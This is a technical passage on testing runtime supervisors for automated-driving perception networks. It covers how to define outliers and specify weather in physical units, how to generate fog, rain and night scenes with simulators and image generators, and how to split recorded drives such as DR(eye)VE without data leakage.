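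On unfamiliar classes, all of this ideal supervisor's alarms were correct, because the network has no output for those classes and so misclassifies every such image. In most of these scenarios, however, the supervisor missed more than 7% of the errors, and all the missed errors were on inliers. On the altered images and the attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

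The 7% probably understates the problem for driving, because it depends on how many outliers the test contains. A network with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 inliers. The ideal supervisor catches 94% of all errors (10,000 of 10,630) if the tester adds 10,000 images of unfamiliar classes, but only 14% (100 of 730) if the tester adds 100. On roads where outliers are rare, most errors could come from ordinary scenes.

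Guérin and colleagues also compared six real supervisors across the 54 scenarios, and the supervisors ranked differently under the two definitions. One of them, Outside-the-Box, accepts an image only if the network's internal values fall within the ranges seen in training. It caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of outliers. A developer who wants to catch errors could therefore choose the wrong supervisor by relying on an outlier test.

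The definition also matters when engineers build the supervisor. One of the networks misread 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and it makes little sense to teach a supervisor that these are safe. When Guérin and colleagues left out misread training images, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also adopts the error definition, partly because that definition doesn't require deciding what counts as out of distribution.

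### The trouble with counting errors

Guérin and colleagues say that errors are easy to count because labelled datasets exist, but this holds only for the images in those datasets, and nobody can label every scene a car will meet. Dario and colleagues call the network's scope "purely theoretical" because finding it would require the true answer for every possible image. A supervisor may catch every error in 2,000 labelled foggy frames and still miss errors in smoke or a sandstorm.

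Testers who use the other definitions also need example scenes, but they only have to know that a frame shows a sandstorm, not where each pedestrian stands. In a real sandstorm, a human labeller may be unable to see the pedestrians. A simulator avoids this problem because it places every object and can output the correct labels, but only for scenes someone thought to simulate.

Testers also have to decide what counts as an error. Dario and colleagues counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a box that matched no runway, and they accepted a match only at an intersection over union of at least 0.7. Most applications use 0.5, and at that threshold some of the errors would have counted as correct detections and some of the correct alarms as false alarms. The rule suits images with a single runway, but in a city street with thirty objects, one badly placed box around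 a distant parked car would make the whole frame an error. A driving test therefore needs a rule about which objects matter.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for images on which the network's internal values lack the features its answer should be based on. By that definition, a supervisor should reject such an image even if the network's answer happens to be correct, so the term can now refer to two different sets of images.

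### How the three definitions fit together

Dario and colleagues treat the definitions as describing different dangers. They draw the training distribution and the network's scope as partly overlapping regions inside the ODD. This is a simplification, as their own training data showed, but it separates three kinds of dangerous image: those outside the ODD, those inside it but unlike the training data, and those like the training data that the network still misreads. Hodge and colleagues make a similar division, using traffic signs as an example. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings.

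The runway experiment used a separate monitor for each danger, and Dario and colleagues scored all the monitors against the network's errors. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the ordinary test images. The percentages below are shares of all the test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct readings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD rules | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Image compared with training data | 4.1% | 15.0% |
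| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Together they caught about three quarters as many errors as they would have with no overlap, so they mostly found different errors. This supports using the first two definitions to decide what to build and which scenes to test, and network errors to measure the benefit. For labelled frames, a tester can easily report both counts. If the ODD excludes fog, the 70 alarms on correctly read frames follow from that rule, and engineers who find them unacceptable should change the rule rather than the supervisor.

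### Writing the specification

"The supervisor should reject fog" is too vague to test. A usable specification names the factor that changes, holds everything else fixed, grades the factor in physical units and states where alarms should begin. Khastgir provides the units and, for most factors, suggested grades:

| Factor | Measured by | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above 100 |
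| Snow | Visibility | Light above 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Fog | Meteorological optical range in metres | None given |
| Light | Lux | Day above 2,000, low light from 1 to 2,000, night below 1 |

The meteorological optical range is the distance over which the air dims a beam of light to 5% of its original strength, and a simulator can use it to compute fog density. BSI, the British standards body, withdrew the 2020 document in March 2025 and now offers *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025) to help users apply the ISO standard that grew out of the withdrawn document. The old grades are still a convenient scale if the tester records the numbers as well as the names.

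A label such as "heavy rain" can cover rates on both sides of an ODD's limit. Khastgir's examples include a trial in a London park whose ODD allowed rain up to 10 mm/h. "Heavy rain" runs from 7.6 to 50 mm/h, so a tester with only that label couldn't tell which of the supervisor's alarms were correct. The rate also needs a stated period and area, because rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres. A one-minute average of 9 mm/h may include moments well above 10 mm/h.

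A specification for the highway supervisor might vary only the fog and keep the road, traffic, camera, speed and position of the sun the same. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the test covers clear air and visibilities of 1,000, 500, 300, 200, 100 and 50 metres, and the ODD ends at 200 metres. The supervisor must raise an alarm at 100 metres and below and must not raise one at 300 metres and above. At 200 metres the tester records the alarms but does not score them, since a small error in the visibility would move a frame across the limit. This follows ISO's advice to sort test scenarios into those inside, outside and at the boundary of the ODD.

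The tester should also run the perception network at each grade to check whether the limit is in the right place. If errors rise steeply once visibility drops to 500 metres, the ODD allows fog the network can't handle. Guérin and colleagues mention a less ambiguous way to define an outlier set, which is to count a set as out of distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen value. In their brightness test, an accuracy limit of 80% would put the boundary between factors 2 and 3. This method applies to a set of images rather than a single image, and accuracy has to be measured again for each new network.

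Testing fog at several densities can also show that a supervisor reacts much more strongly than the network does. As Dario and colleagues thickened the fog in three steps, the runway network's error rate rose from 24% to 26% to 29%, while the image monitor's rejection rate rose from 40% to 79% to 95%. A test with only the heaviest fog would not have shown that the gap was already wide at the middle setting. But the steps are image filter settings, so nobody can convert them into metres of visibility for an ODD.

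### Metamorphic tests

Some requirements are easier to state for a pair of images than for one. A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. *MarMot* (2023) applies this idea to monitoring a car as it drives. It gives the example of an image classifier, whose output should hardly change when an image is brightened slightly. *DeepTest* (2017) had already tested driving networks this way, requiring the steering angle to stay about the same when only the weather or light in the image changed.

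The repainted cars that Henriksson and colleagues suggested for the simulator are a metamorphic test of the supervisor, in which the alarm should stay off. They also proposed the opposite kind: adding heavy fog, or replacing asphalt with gravel, should raise an alarm if the specification excludes it. For an image $x$, a copy $x_c$ with a repainted car and a copy $x_f$ with excluded fog, the requirements are

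$$|s(x_c) - s(x)| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad s(x_f) > t$$

where $s$ is the anomaly score, $t$ the threshold and $\varepsilon$ the change the tester tolerates. Both are necessary, because a supervisor that never raises an alarm passes the colour test and one that always does passes the fog test. With fog at several densities, the tester can also require the score to rise as visibility falls.

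*DeepTest* warns that a tight tolerance $\varepsilon$ flags harmless differences and a loose one misses real faults. It allows the steering to vary by about as much as the network's error on the original images. For a supervisor, the variation between the scores of neighbouring sunny frames might be a reasonable starting value for $\varepsilon$.

These tests need no labelled objects, so they partly avoid the labelling problem, but they can conflict with the error definition. If the repainted car is pale grey against a pale sky, the perception network may no longer detect it. A supervisor that then raises an alarm fails the colour test, even though the alarm is correct. The tester should run the perception network on both images and set aside any pair in which what it detects changes, because in those pairs the new colour has exposed a fault in the network.

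## Making fog, rain, night and city scenes with simulators and image generators

Once a specification names the condition to test, for example fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the tester needs images of it. The tester can render the whole scene in a simulator, add an effect to real photographs, or use a trained image generator to redraw existing images. To judge the results, the tester needs to know how fog, rain and darkness change the light that reaches the camera.

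### Fog by day

Fog weakens the light that travels from an object to the camera, and it adds daylight that the droplets scatter into the camera from all sides. The standard model has one term for each effect:

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $I(x)$ is the colour of pixel $x$ in the foggy image, $J(x)$ is its colour in clear air, and $A$ is the colour of the scattered daylight. The transmission $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that gets through. It falls as the distance $d(x)$ grows, and it falls faster when the attenuation coefficient $\beta$ is larger.

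In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) used this model to add fog to street photographs. Visibility is the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, which is $2.996/\beta$.

With $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, the visibility is about 150 m, and the fog transmits a fraction $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ of the light from a car 50 m away. Suppose the car's dark tyre has a pixel value of 40, its pale door 200, and the fog 220. (This treats pixel values as amounts of light.) In the fog, the tyre becomes about 154 and the door about 213. The difference between them falls from 160 to 59, or 37% of the original contrast.

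The fog levels in the highway specification worked out earlier correspond to these settings:

| Visibility | $\beta$ per metre | Contrast left at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 86% |
| 500 m | 0.006 | 74% |
| 300 m | 0.010 | 61% |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 47% |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 22% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 5% |

The model makes the fog equally thick everywhere, while real fog often drifts in banks. It also leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so a photograph taken on a sunny day keeps its sharp shadows and unlit cars however much fog the tester adds. In real fog, there are no sharp shadows and many drivers have their lights on.

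### Headlights in fog at night

The daytime model uses a single value of $A$ for the whole image, which is reasonable when the light in the fog comes from the sky. At night it comes mostly from lamps. *Nighttime Haze Removal with Illumination Correction* (2016) points out that the light scattered by haze at night depends on the lamps' positions and colours. No single value of $A$ can reproduce this. Setting $A$ to pale grey produces a grey wall in the dark, while setting it to black dims an oncoming headlight with distance but gives it no halo.

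Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Visibility in Nighttime Haze Images*, use a model in which the scattered light varies across the image and each lamp has a glow:

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A(x)\,\big(1 - t(x)\big) + L_s(x) * \mathrm{APSF}$$

$L_s$ is an image of the lamps alone. The atmospheric point spread function (APSF) describes how fog spreads light from a single point, and the convolution $*$ puts a copy of this spread around every lamp. To find the lamps, Jin and colleagues select pixels in which at least one colour channel exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, then refine the outlines. They add the glow and some random noise to clear night photographs.

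This method was built to train a network that removes glow, but a tester could use it to make outliers, with some limits. A white sign can pass the brightness test and get a halo. The method also computes one spread for the whole image, so a lamp 10 m away and a lamp 100 m away get halos of the same shape. The car's own headlights light up the fog right in front of the camera, but they are outside the picture, so the tester would have to include their light in $A(x)$.

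*Multi-Knowledge-oriented Nighttime Haze Imaging Enhancer for Vision-driven Intelligent Systems* (2025) extends the daytime equation differently, adding a factor that darkens the scene and a term for sensor noise. The equation has no separate term for glow, so it suits an unlit road better than a street full of headlights.

### Rain

Rain changes the camera image through drops in the air, drops on the lens and water on the road. A drop in the air leaves a streak because it moves while the shutter is open. A drop falling at 6 m/s moves 6 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure. Distant drops merge and look like thin fog.

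*MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) simulates every raindrop, with sizes and falling speeds taken from observations of real rain. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, has settings for the amount of rain and for wind, which changes the direction of the drops.

A drop on the lens or windscreen can bend or blur the same part of the image for seconds, while a rain streak is usually gone in the next frame. A supervisor that averages its anomaly score over several frames will smooth out the streaks but not the drop. Testers should check that their simulator applies lens effects to the camera they record from. In CARLA's source file *Weather.h* (2026), the rain effect for the lens belongs to the main view, and according to a comment in the file, the software manages the sensor cameras separately.

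Wet asphalt reflects headlights and vehicles and can make lane markings hard to see. CARLA has separate settings for puddles and wetness, and *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (2022) reports that CARLA can largely reproduce reflections, shadows and lens flare. However, CARLA's list of weather parameters does not include snow or the spray that other vehicles throw up, which on a fast highway can reduce visibility more than the rain itself.

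The simulated rain is also purely visual. According to *1st. World and client*, a page of CARLA's documentation, weather does not affect the physics, so a car brakes as well on a wet road as on a dry one. The documentation of Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes, repeats CARLA's note that rain and puddles affect only the colour camera. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, works as if the air were clear. A supervisor that compares camera and lidar would therefore seem better in this rain than it really is. *SCOPE* (2024), a dataset of traffic scenes, avoids the problem by adding weather to the lidar data with a separate program. It also adds rain and fog of adjustable intensity to the CARLA camera images after rendering.

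### Night

Darkening a daytime photograph does not make a convincing night image, partly because the result has too little noise. Light arrives as individual photons, and a pixel that collects $N$ of them on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. A daytime pixel with 10,000 photons has noise of 1%. At night the same pixel might collect 100 photons and have noise of 10%, but a daytime photograph darkened by a factor of 100 still has noise of 1%. Franchi and colleagues avoid this by simulating how the sensor turns photons into electrons, the electrons into a voltage and the voltage into a pixel value.

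Light also comes from different places at night. A daytime photograph has a bright sky and unlit windows, while at night the brightest parts are street lamps, headlights and their reflections. Lamps glow even in clear air, and *From Generation to Suppression* (2023) models a clear night by removing the scattered daylight and keeping only the glow of nearby light sources. A simulator can switch on the lamps and let them light the scene, but an effect applied to a photograph can't easily show how a parked car would look under a street lamp that was off in the original.

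In CARLA, the tester makes night by lowering the sun. The dataset *SHIFT* labels images "night" when the sun is 2° or 3° below the horizon and "dark night" at 4° or 5°. On a real road, all four angles fall within civil twilight, when people can usually see objects without lamps. The simulated sky may well be darker than the real one at the same angle, so a tester can't determine from the angle alone whether an image counts as night under a specification that defines night in lux.

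### From the highway to the city

To turn a highway scene into a city scene, the tester has to load a different map rather than change a single setting. The new map changes the buildings, junctions, road width and amount of visible sky, and the tester usually has to change the traffic as well. It helps to make these changes in stages. A run on the city map with no traffic shows how the supervisor reacts to the streets alone, and adding cars and then pedestrians shows how much each contributes. The tester can't separate these effects with only a finished set of busy city images.

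The simulator's stock of objects also affects how different the city looks from the highway. CARLA's makers built eight towns from a little over 40 building models, according to *SELMA* (2022), a dataset that uses these towns. Franchi and colleagues had about 300 models of people and 150 of vehicles.

### Full simulators: CARLA, SHIFT and MUAD

A simulator gives the tester exact labels, repeatable scenes and the distance from the camera at every pixel. *CARLA* (2017) describes a simulator with 18 combinations of light and weather. Newer versions of it let the tester set each factor, such as cloud, rain or fog density, as a separate number.

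These numbers mostly have no physical unit. For fog, the tester can work out a physical value by placing a black-and-white board on the simulated road and comparing its contrast with and without fog. Image files store dark tones brighter than they are, so the tester should first convert pixel values back to amounts of light. If fog reduces the contrast at 50 m to a quarter, then $\beta = \ln 4 / 50 \approx 0.028$ and the visibility is about 108 m. A second board at 25 m should keep half its contrast. If it keeps much more, the fog starts some way in front of the camera. The result holds only for the simulator version tested. CARLA 0.10.0, for instance, moved to a new graphics engine, and the same settings may look different there.

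*SHIFT* (2022) is the most systematic use of CARLA for this purpose. Sun, Segu and colleagues generated 4,850 sequences with about 2.5 million labelled frames. In 4,250 of the sequences, which last 50 seconds each, the conditions stay fixed. They chose the time of day, the weather, the number of vehicles and the number of pedestrians independently, with each option equally likely, so fog is as common on empty roads as on crowded ones. But each sequence starts from a random state, so a foggy frame has no matching frame in clear weather, and a tester can compare only averages.

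The other 600 sequences change gradually, for example from clear to rainy and back again. They are useful for testing when an alarm starts and whether it stops once the weather clears. Most last 20 seconds, and the longest last about 33 minutes. (The main text and the appendix give different counts for each length, but both total 600.) A supervisor that compares each frame with the last few might detect rain that arrives in ten seconds but miss the same rain building up over 15 minutes.

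Sun and colleagues trained networks on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. The table gives the average intersection over union for a network that labels every pixel, and the mean average precision for one that draws boxes around objects. Mean average precision is higher when the network finds more of the objects and draws fewer wrong boxes.

| Condition | Pixel labelling | Object detection |
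|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6% | 46.9% |
| Overcast | 79.4% | 41.1% |
| Fog | 62.4% | 21.0% |
| Rain | 54.6% | 41.3% |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8% | 37.3% |
| Night | 42.8% | 15.4% |

Rain reduced the pixel-labelling network's accuracy more than fog did, but the object detector lost little accuracy in rain and more than half its accuracy in fog. This may be because puddles change large areas of road without hiding many cars. A supervisor that rejected all the rain images would be far more useful to the pixel-labelling network than to the object detector.

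The drop also depends on training. In a smaller experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a pixel-labelling network of the same type on 5,000 reduced images. It scored 69.1% on clear days and 8.9% at night. The difficulty of a "night" set therefore depends on the network, so the tester has to measure it for the one in the car.

Franchi and colleagues designed MUAD to combine bad weather with unknown objects. It has 10,413 images: 3,420 for training, 492 for validation and 6,501 for testing. The training and validation images show normal weather and leave out nine kinds of object, including bicycles, trains, cows and garbage bags. Franchi and colleagues divided the test images as follows:

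| Test images | Normal weather | Medium fog, rain or snow | Heavy fog, rain or snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without unknown objects | 653 | 605 | 602 |
| With unknown objects | 1,668 | 1,552 | 1,421 |

(The 653 include 102 images with the sun directly overhead.)

This design lets a tester measure how much harder unknown objects are to find in bad weather. With the softmax score on a common segmentation network, the AUROC for unknown objects fell from 0.86 in normal weather to 0.63 in medium and 0.60 in heavy weather. A supervisor that detects a cow on a clear road may miss it in the rain, and testing unknown objects and bad weather separately would not show this.

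MUAD is less suited to testing a single kind of weather. Each weather set mixes fog, rain and snow, so the overall score on a set can't be attributed to any one of them. Franchi and colleagues chose the amounts by eye because they knew of no standard way to measure the intensity of bad weather in driving scenes. A third of the images show night, apparently in the training set too, so a tester would have to remove the night images from the training set before using night as the outlier condition.

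### Fog added to real photographs

A simulated car park or hedge rarely looks as varied as a real one. Testers can keep the real scene and add only the weather, as Sakaridis and colleagues did with Foggy Cityscapes. They applied the daytime fog model to photographs from Cityscapes and produced 20,550 foggy images. The dataset has five versions, with visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m. Each foggy image is paired with its clear original and can use the same labels, because adding fog doesn't move any objects.

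The fog model needs the distance to every pixel, which a photograph doesn't contain. Cityscapes includes pairs of pictures from two cameras side by side, and software can estimate distance from the shift between the two pictures. These estimates have errors and large holes. Sakaridis and colleagues first discard the estimates for pixels whose colours don't match between the two pictures. They then divide the image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fit a flat surface to each patch that has enough reliable distances. They give each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. Finally, they smooth the transmission with a filter that follows the edges in the photograph.

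Many of the results still did not look like real fog, because most of the original scenes were sunny. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected scenes that had an overcast sky and in which the fog colour came from a pixel that was actually sky. Of the 3,475 photographs with detailed labels, only 550 met both conditions. For size and variety, they also kept all 20,000 foggy images from a part of Cityscapes with rougher labels. The 550 are the safer choice for testing a supervisor, because the 20,000 often combine fog with hard shadows, and an alarm might be a response to this odd combination.

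Fog is the easiest weather to add this way because the model needs little more than a distance for each pixel. For rain, the tester would also have to make the road look wet and add reflections of the surrounding scene, including parts the photograph doesn't show.

### Learned image generators

An image generator learns what weather looks like from examples. DeepRoad, a tool for testing steering networks that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, learns from two collections of road images, one sunny and one with snow or rain, which do not have to show the same roads. Its method, UNIT, trains an encoder and a decoder for each collection, and both encoders map their images into the same space of codes. UNIT also trains further networks to distinguish the decoders' output from real photographs, and trains the decoders to produce images that those networks classify as real. To make a snowy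 version of a sunny image, DeepRoad encodes it with the sunny encoder and decodes it with the snowy decoder. It then checks whether the steering angle is about the same for both images, as DeepTest did with simpler image filters.

The tester controls the weather only through the choice of training images, and cannot set the rainfall in millimetres. Any other difference between the image collections can also appear in the generated images. If most of the snow images come from forest roads, for example, the generator may add trees. The method is still in use. The French project PRISSMA, which studied how to test automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024, used unpaired image translation to make slight and dense fog (Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues, *Proofs-of-Concept Final Report*).

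Diffusion models can take more guidance. Since version 0.9.16, testers can connect CARLA to Cosmos Transfer, a generator from NVIDIA. CARLA renders a colour video and matching videos of the object classes, distances and edges. Cosmos Transfer follows these while a text prompt determines the appearance, so the same simulated drive can be shown on a foggy morning or a wet evening. However, the release note, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* by MattRoweEAIF (2025), lists buildings and vehicles among the things that vary, along with weather and lighting. This variety is useful in training data, but a supervisor test meant to add only fog may also change the buildings or vehicles.

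Neural rendering starts from a recorded drive. In NVIDIA's NuRec, which CARLA supports, neural networks use the camera and lidar data to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions. CARLA's *AI Rendering* says the user can then change the car's path or the sensor arrangement. CARLA's guide to NuRec adds that developers can insert objects, such as a child running after a ball. The weather is harder to change because the light and shadows of the recorded day are part of the reconstruction. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* therefore assigns reconstruction to NuRec and changes in weather and lighting to the Cosmos generators.

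The newest generators are driving world models, which produce the sensor data of a whole drive and respond to the car's actions. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, introduced the Waymo World Model as an alternative to reconstruction, whose images can break down when the simulated route is too far from the recorded one. Engineers can set the car's route, the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also use text to change the time of day and the weather or to describe an entirely new scene. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that the model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into matching camera and lidar data. That would give lidar-based supervisors the weather data that CARLA lacks, if fog affects the generated lidar data as it affects real lidar data. The claims about the model's realism come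 from Waymo itself. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, a general world model, also lets users change the weather with text while the scene is running.

Text prompts are flexible but imprecise. "Dense fog" might produce 50 m of visibility in one video and 150 m in the next. When the distances are known, as in scenes from CARLA, the tester can estimate the visibility from the loss of contrast, as with the board. If objects at 25 and 50 m imply very different values of $\beta$, the generator has produced something that looks like fog but doesn't thicken with distance as real fog does.

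| Method | How the tester sets the weather | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | One number for each factor, usually without a physical unit | Exact |
| Fog added to photographs | Visibility in metres | Taken from the clear photograph |
| Learned generator | Training images or a text prompt | Correct only if the generator leaves the objects alone |

A full simulator is the best choice for a first test of a highway supervisor, because it is the only method that lets the tester change the fog alone and know exactly what is in each image. Adding fog to existing images is a good second test because the scenes are real. Image generators are most useful for finding unexpected failures, which the tester can then try to reproduce in a simulator.

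### Faults to look for

The typical fault of added fog is that it is computed from wrong distances. If a truck is 100 m away and the software places part of it at 20 m, then with $\beta = 0.02$ that part gets a transmission of 0.67 instead of 0.14, and a nearly clear patch appears on a truck that should have almost vanished. Sakaridis and colleagues replace doubtful distances only if they differ from the fitted surface by more than 50 m, so smaller errors can remain. Even so, a network trained on their images is more accurate in real fog than one trained on images in which each hole was filled with the nearest known distance. A tester can find wrongly fogged patches by displaying the transmission as a greyscale picture and looking for jumps inside a single object. Simulators avoid the problem because the true distances are available.

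Repeated objects are a weakness of simulators. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a survey of open-source tools, warns that CARLA's small library can lead networks to overfit to its maps and objects. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which tests whether networks detect different pedestrians equally well in bad weather, found only 50 pedestrian models available. If the same few cars appear in the supervisor's training and test images, inliers get low anomaly scores because those cars were in the training images. To check for this, the tester can leave some vehicles and one map out of the training images, then test the supervisor on them in clear weather. If the scores rise sharply, the supervisor has learned the objects more than the driving conditions.

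Weather settings often change more than their name suggests. In SHIFT, even light rain comes with 70% cloud, puddles and a little fog. In the gradual sequences, a tenth of the way from clear weather to full rain, cloud and puddles are already at 40 while rain is at 25, so an alarm at that point may be a reaction to the clouds. The accuracy figures help to separate the two, because an overcast sky alone lowered the pixel-labelling network's accuracy by 4 percentage points and rain lowered it by 29. A tester should run the same check on the supervisor, first with clouds and then with rain. Heavy fog in SHIFT is denser than light fog and also starts farther away, with the start distance set to 20 instead of 15.

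Traffic can also change with the weather. Fewer people walk in heavy rain, so a supervisor trained on scenes with pedestrians might raise an alarm because the pavements are empty rather than because of the rain. In a simulator, traffic can change by accident if the foggy run starts with a different random seed. The simulator labels every object, so the tester can compare the number of vehicles and pedestrians per frame in the clear and foggy runs. Twin images should have identical object lists.

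Learned generators can also alter the objects in a scene. When Gruyer and colleagues used AI methods to make images from the simulator Pro-SiVIC more realistic, one set of results lost its raindrops but kept the fog, with an effect like clouds of smoke. In others, the road at an intersection changed. If a straight lane now bends, the old labels are wrong. The test then counts a perception network as wrong when it detects the new lane correctly, and counts a false alarm from the supervisor as correct.

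To check the labels on the generated images, it is safer to have people compare a sample of image pairs, looking especially at small and distant objects, than to run a second network, which may also fail in fog. The tester should also ask the generator for a clear-weather version of each clear scene. If the supervisor raises an alarm on these, it is reacting to traces of the generator, and its alarms on the generated fog are not evidence that it detects fog.

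## Taking shifted scenes from recorded drives

A tester can look for fog or darkness in recordings of real drives instead of generating it. This avoids the repeated car models and misplaced fog of synthetic scenes. But the tester is limited to existing recordings, often made for another purpose, and has to rely on their tags.

### Splitting DR(eye)VE by its tags

The night and rain cases in the 2019 framework come from DR(eye)VE, a dataset made to study where drivers look. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) describes 74 five-minute drives. Eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses while a roof-mounted camera filmed the road. Each drive has tags for time of day (morning, evening or night), weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), landscape (downtown, countryside or highway) and driver. Half the drives are for training and half for testing.

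Henriksson and colleagues used the tags as a filter, with dry daylight as the normal condition and night or rain as the outliers. They give only the numbers of frames, but it is easy to work out the drives behind them. The roof camera records 25 frames a second, which makes 7,500 frames per drive, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023), in *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*, report the same number. Dividing by 7,500 gives exactly the number of drives that have the right tags:

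| Set | Frames | Drives | Downtown | Countryside | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (dry, not night) | 120,000 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Test inliers (dry, not night) | 127,500 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Night outliers (dry) | 75,000 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rain outliers (not night) | 60,000 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Two test drives are both dark and rainy, and the counts fit only if neither outlier set includes them. (Palazzi and colleagues put drive 38, a dry night drive, in the training half in their text and in the test half in their table. The 75,000 night frames fit the table.)

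These tags are much coarser than a specification in lux or millimetres per hour. The framework describes its normal condition as daylight, but nine of the 16 training drives have the tag "evening", which could mean full sun or dusk. If some were recorded at dusk, the supervisor learns that half-dark roads are normal, and the night test becomes harder. A tag also covers the whole drive, so a "rainy" drive may include minutes without rain. The tester can check for the first problem by plotting the average brightness of each drive, and for the second by watching the videos.

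Kotseruba and Tsotsos found several faults in DR(eye)VE, including pairs of videos that were out of sync by more than a second and blinks recorded as glances. These faults all concern the gaze data, so they don't matter for a supervisor that only receives images from the roof camera.

### Why drives count more than frames

The 120,000 images in the training set include many near-duplicates, because neighbouring frames are only 0.04 seconds apart. At 50 km/h, the car moves about half a metre in that time, and often it doesn't move at all. Kotseruba and Tsotsos counted 108 stops averaging 334 frames, or 13 seconds of almost the same picture.

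Suppose a tester wants to know the supervisor's average anomaly score in rain and has $k$ drives with $m$ frames each. Some of the variation in the scores is between drives, because each has its own road, traffic and amount of rain. The rest is between the frames of one drive. If $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_f$ are the two standard deviations, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{k\,m}$$

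More frames per drive reduce only the second term. With eight drives of 7,500 frames and both standard deviations equal to 10, the average has a standard error of 3.54. If the tester keeps only every hundredth frame, it rises to 3.56. Sixteen drives would bring it down to 2.5. (The formula even flatters the frames, since it treats those within a drive as independent.)

The same thing happens with misses. If one of the eight rain drives had only a light drizzle and the supervisor accepted all of it, the share of outliers caught would fall by 12.5 percentage points. The tester would learn only one fact about drizzle from those 7,500 misses, and another set of eight drives might have included two drizzly ones or none.

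### Keeping each drive on one side of the split

If a tester pools all the dry frames and picks the test inliers at random, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set and gets a low score. The false alarm rate then looks low and the AUROC high, but the supervisor may still raise alarms on the first unfamiliar dry road.

This mistake, usually called data leakage, happens in industry too. One practitioner quoted in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) had pooled images from different vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) measured the effect on object detection by adding leaked images to a clean split in steps. Each of the first two steps raised the accuracy scores by more than 12%. When the split already leaked, further leakage never raised them by more than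 5%. Testers can therefore check a split by leaking some images on purpose. If the scores hardly improve, the split was probably leaking already.

Keeping test images out of training isn't enough if the training images come from the same recordings. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, took 750 images from their own bad-weather recordings and labelled them by hand for testing. They fine-tuned the object detector YOLOv8 on other images, which a larger model had labelled, and its mean average precision rose from 34% to 50%. But those training images came from the same recordings, at two frames a second, so many test images probably had a training image taken half a second before or after. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising particular streets rather than detecting objects better in fog.

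DR(eye)VE has a similar problem. Palazzi and colleagues validated on the middle 500 frames of each training drive, so every validation frame is within ten seconds of a training frame. The 2019 framework avoids this in its test by taking its inliers from separate drives. However, a tester who used the validation frames to set the alarm threshold would probably set it too low and get more false alarms on new drives than expected.

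Even separate drives can overlap if they use the same roads. Practitioners in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* mention recordings of one location in opposite directions. The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the same problem in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two large driving datasets whose training and test sets often cover the same places. Mapping networks scored significantly lower when researchers separated the sets geographically. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that Cityscapes avoids this problem by placing each city in only one split. DR(eye)VE includes GPS positions, so a tester can check whether its training and test drives share any roads.

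The test inliers and outliers should come from the same roads, because otherwise the supervisor may react to the road instead of the weather.

### What else changes with the weather

Palazzi and colleagues say they designed DR(eye)VE to rule out spurious correlations between driver, weather, traffic, time of day and landscape. Their tags partly support this claim. Seven of the eight drivers appear in the test's eight rain drives, and downtown drives make up similar shares of the test inliers, night outliers and rain outliers. This balance matters because only three of the 16 training drives are downtown. A supervisor that flags city streets as unfamiliar will raise alarms on dry downtown drives as well as rainy ones, so the fault will show up as false alarms and won't be mistaken for an ability to detect rain.

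But eight rain drives are too few to balance everything. Six of them were in the morning, compared with eight of the 17 test inliers. One driver made none of the 16 training drives, and drivers differ in speed and in how closely they follow other cars. The tags also leave out some things that change the images, such as the season. If all the rain fell in one week, the rainy images might also be the only ones with bare trees or wet leaves on the road.

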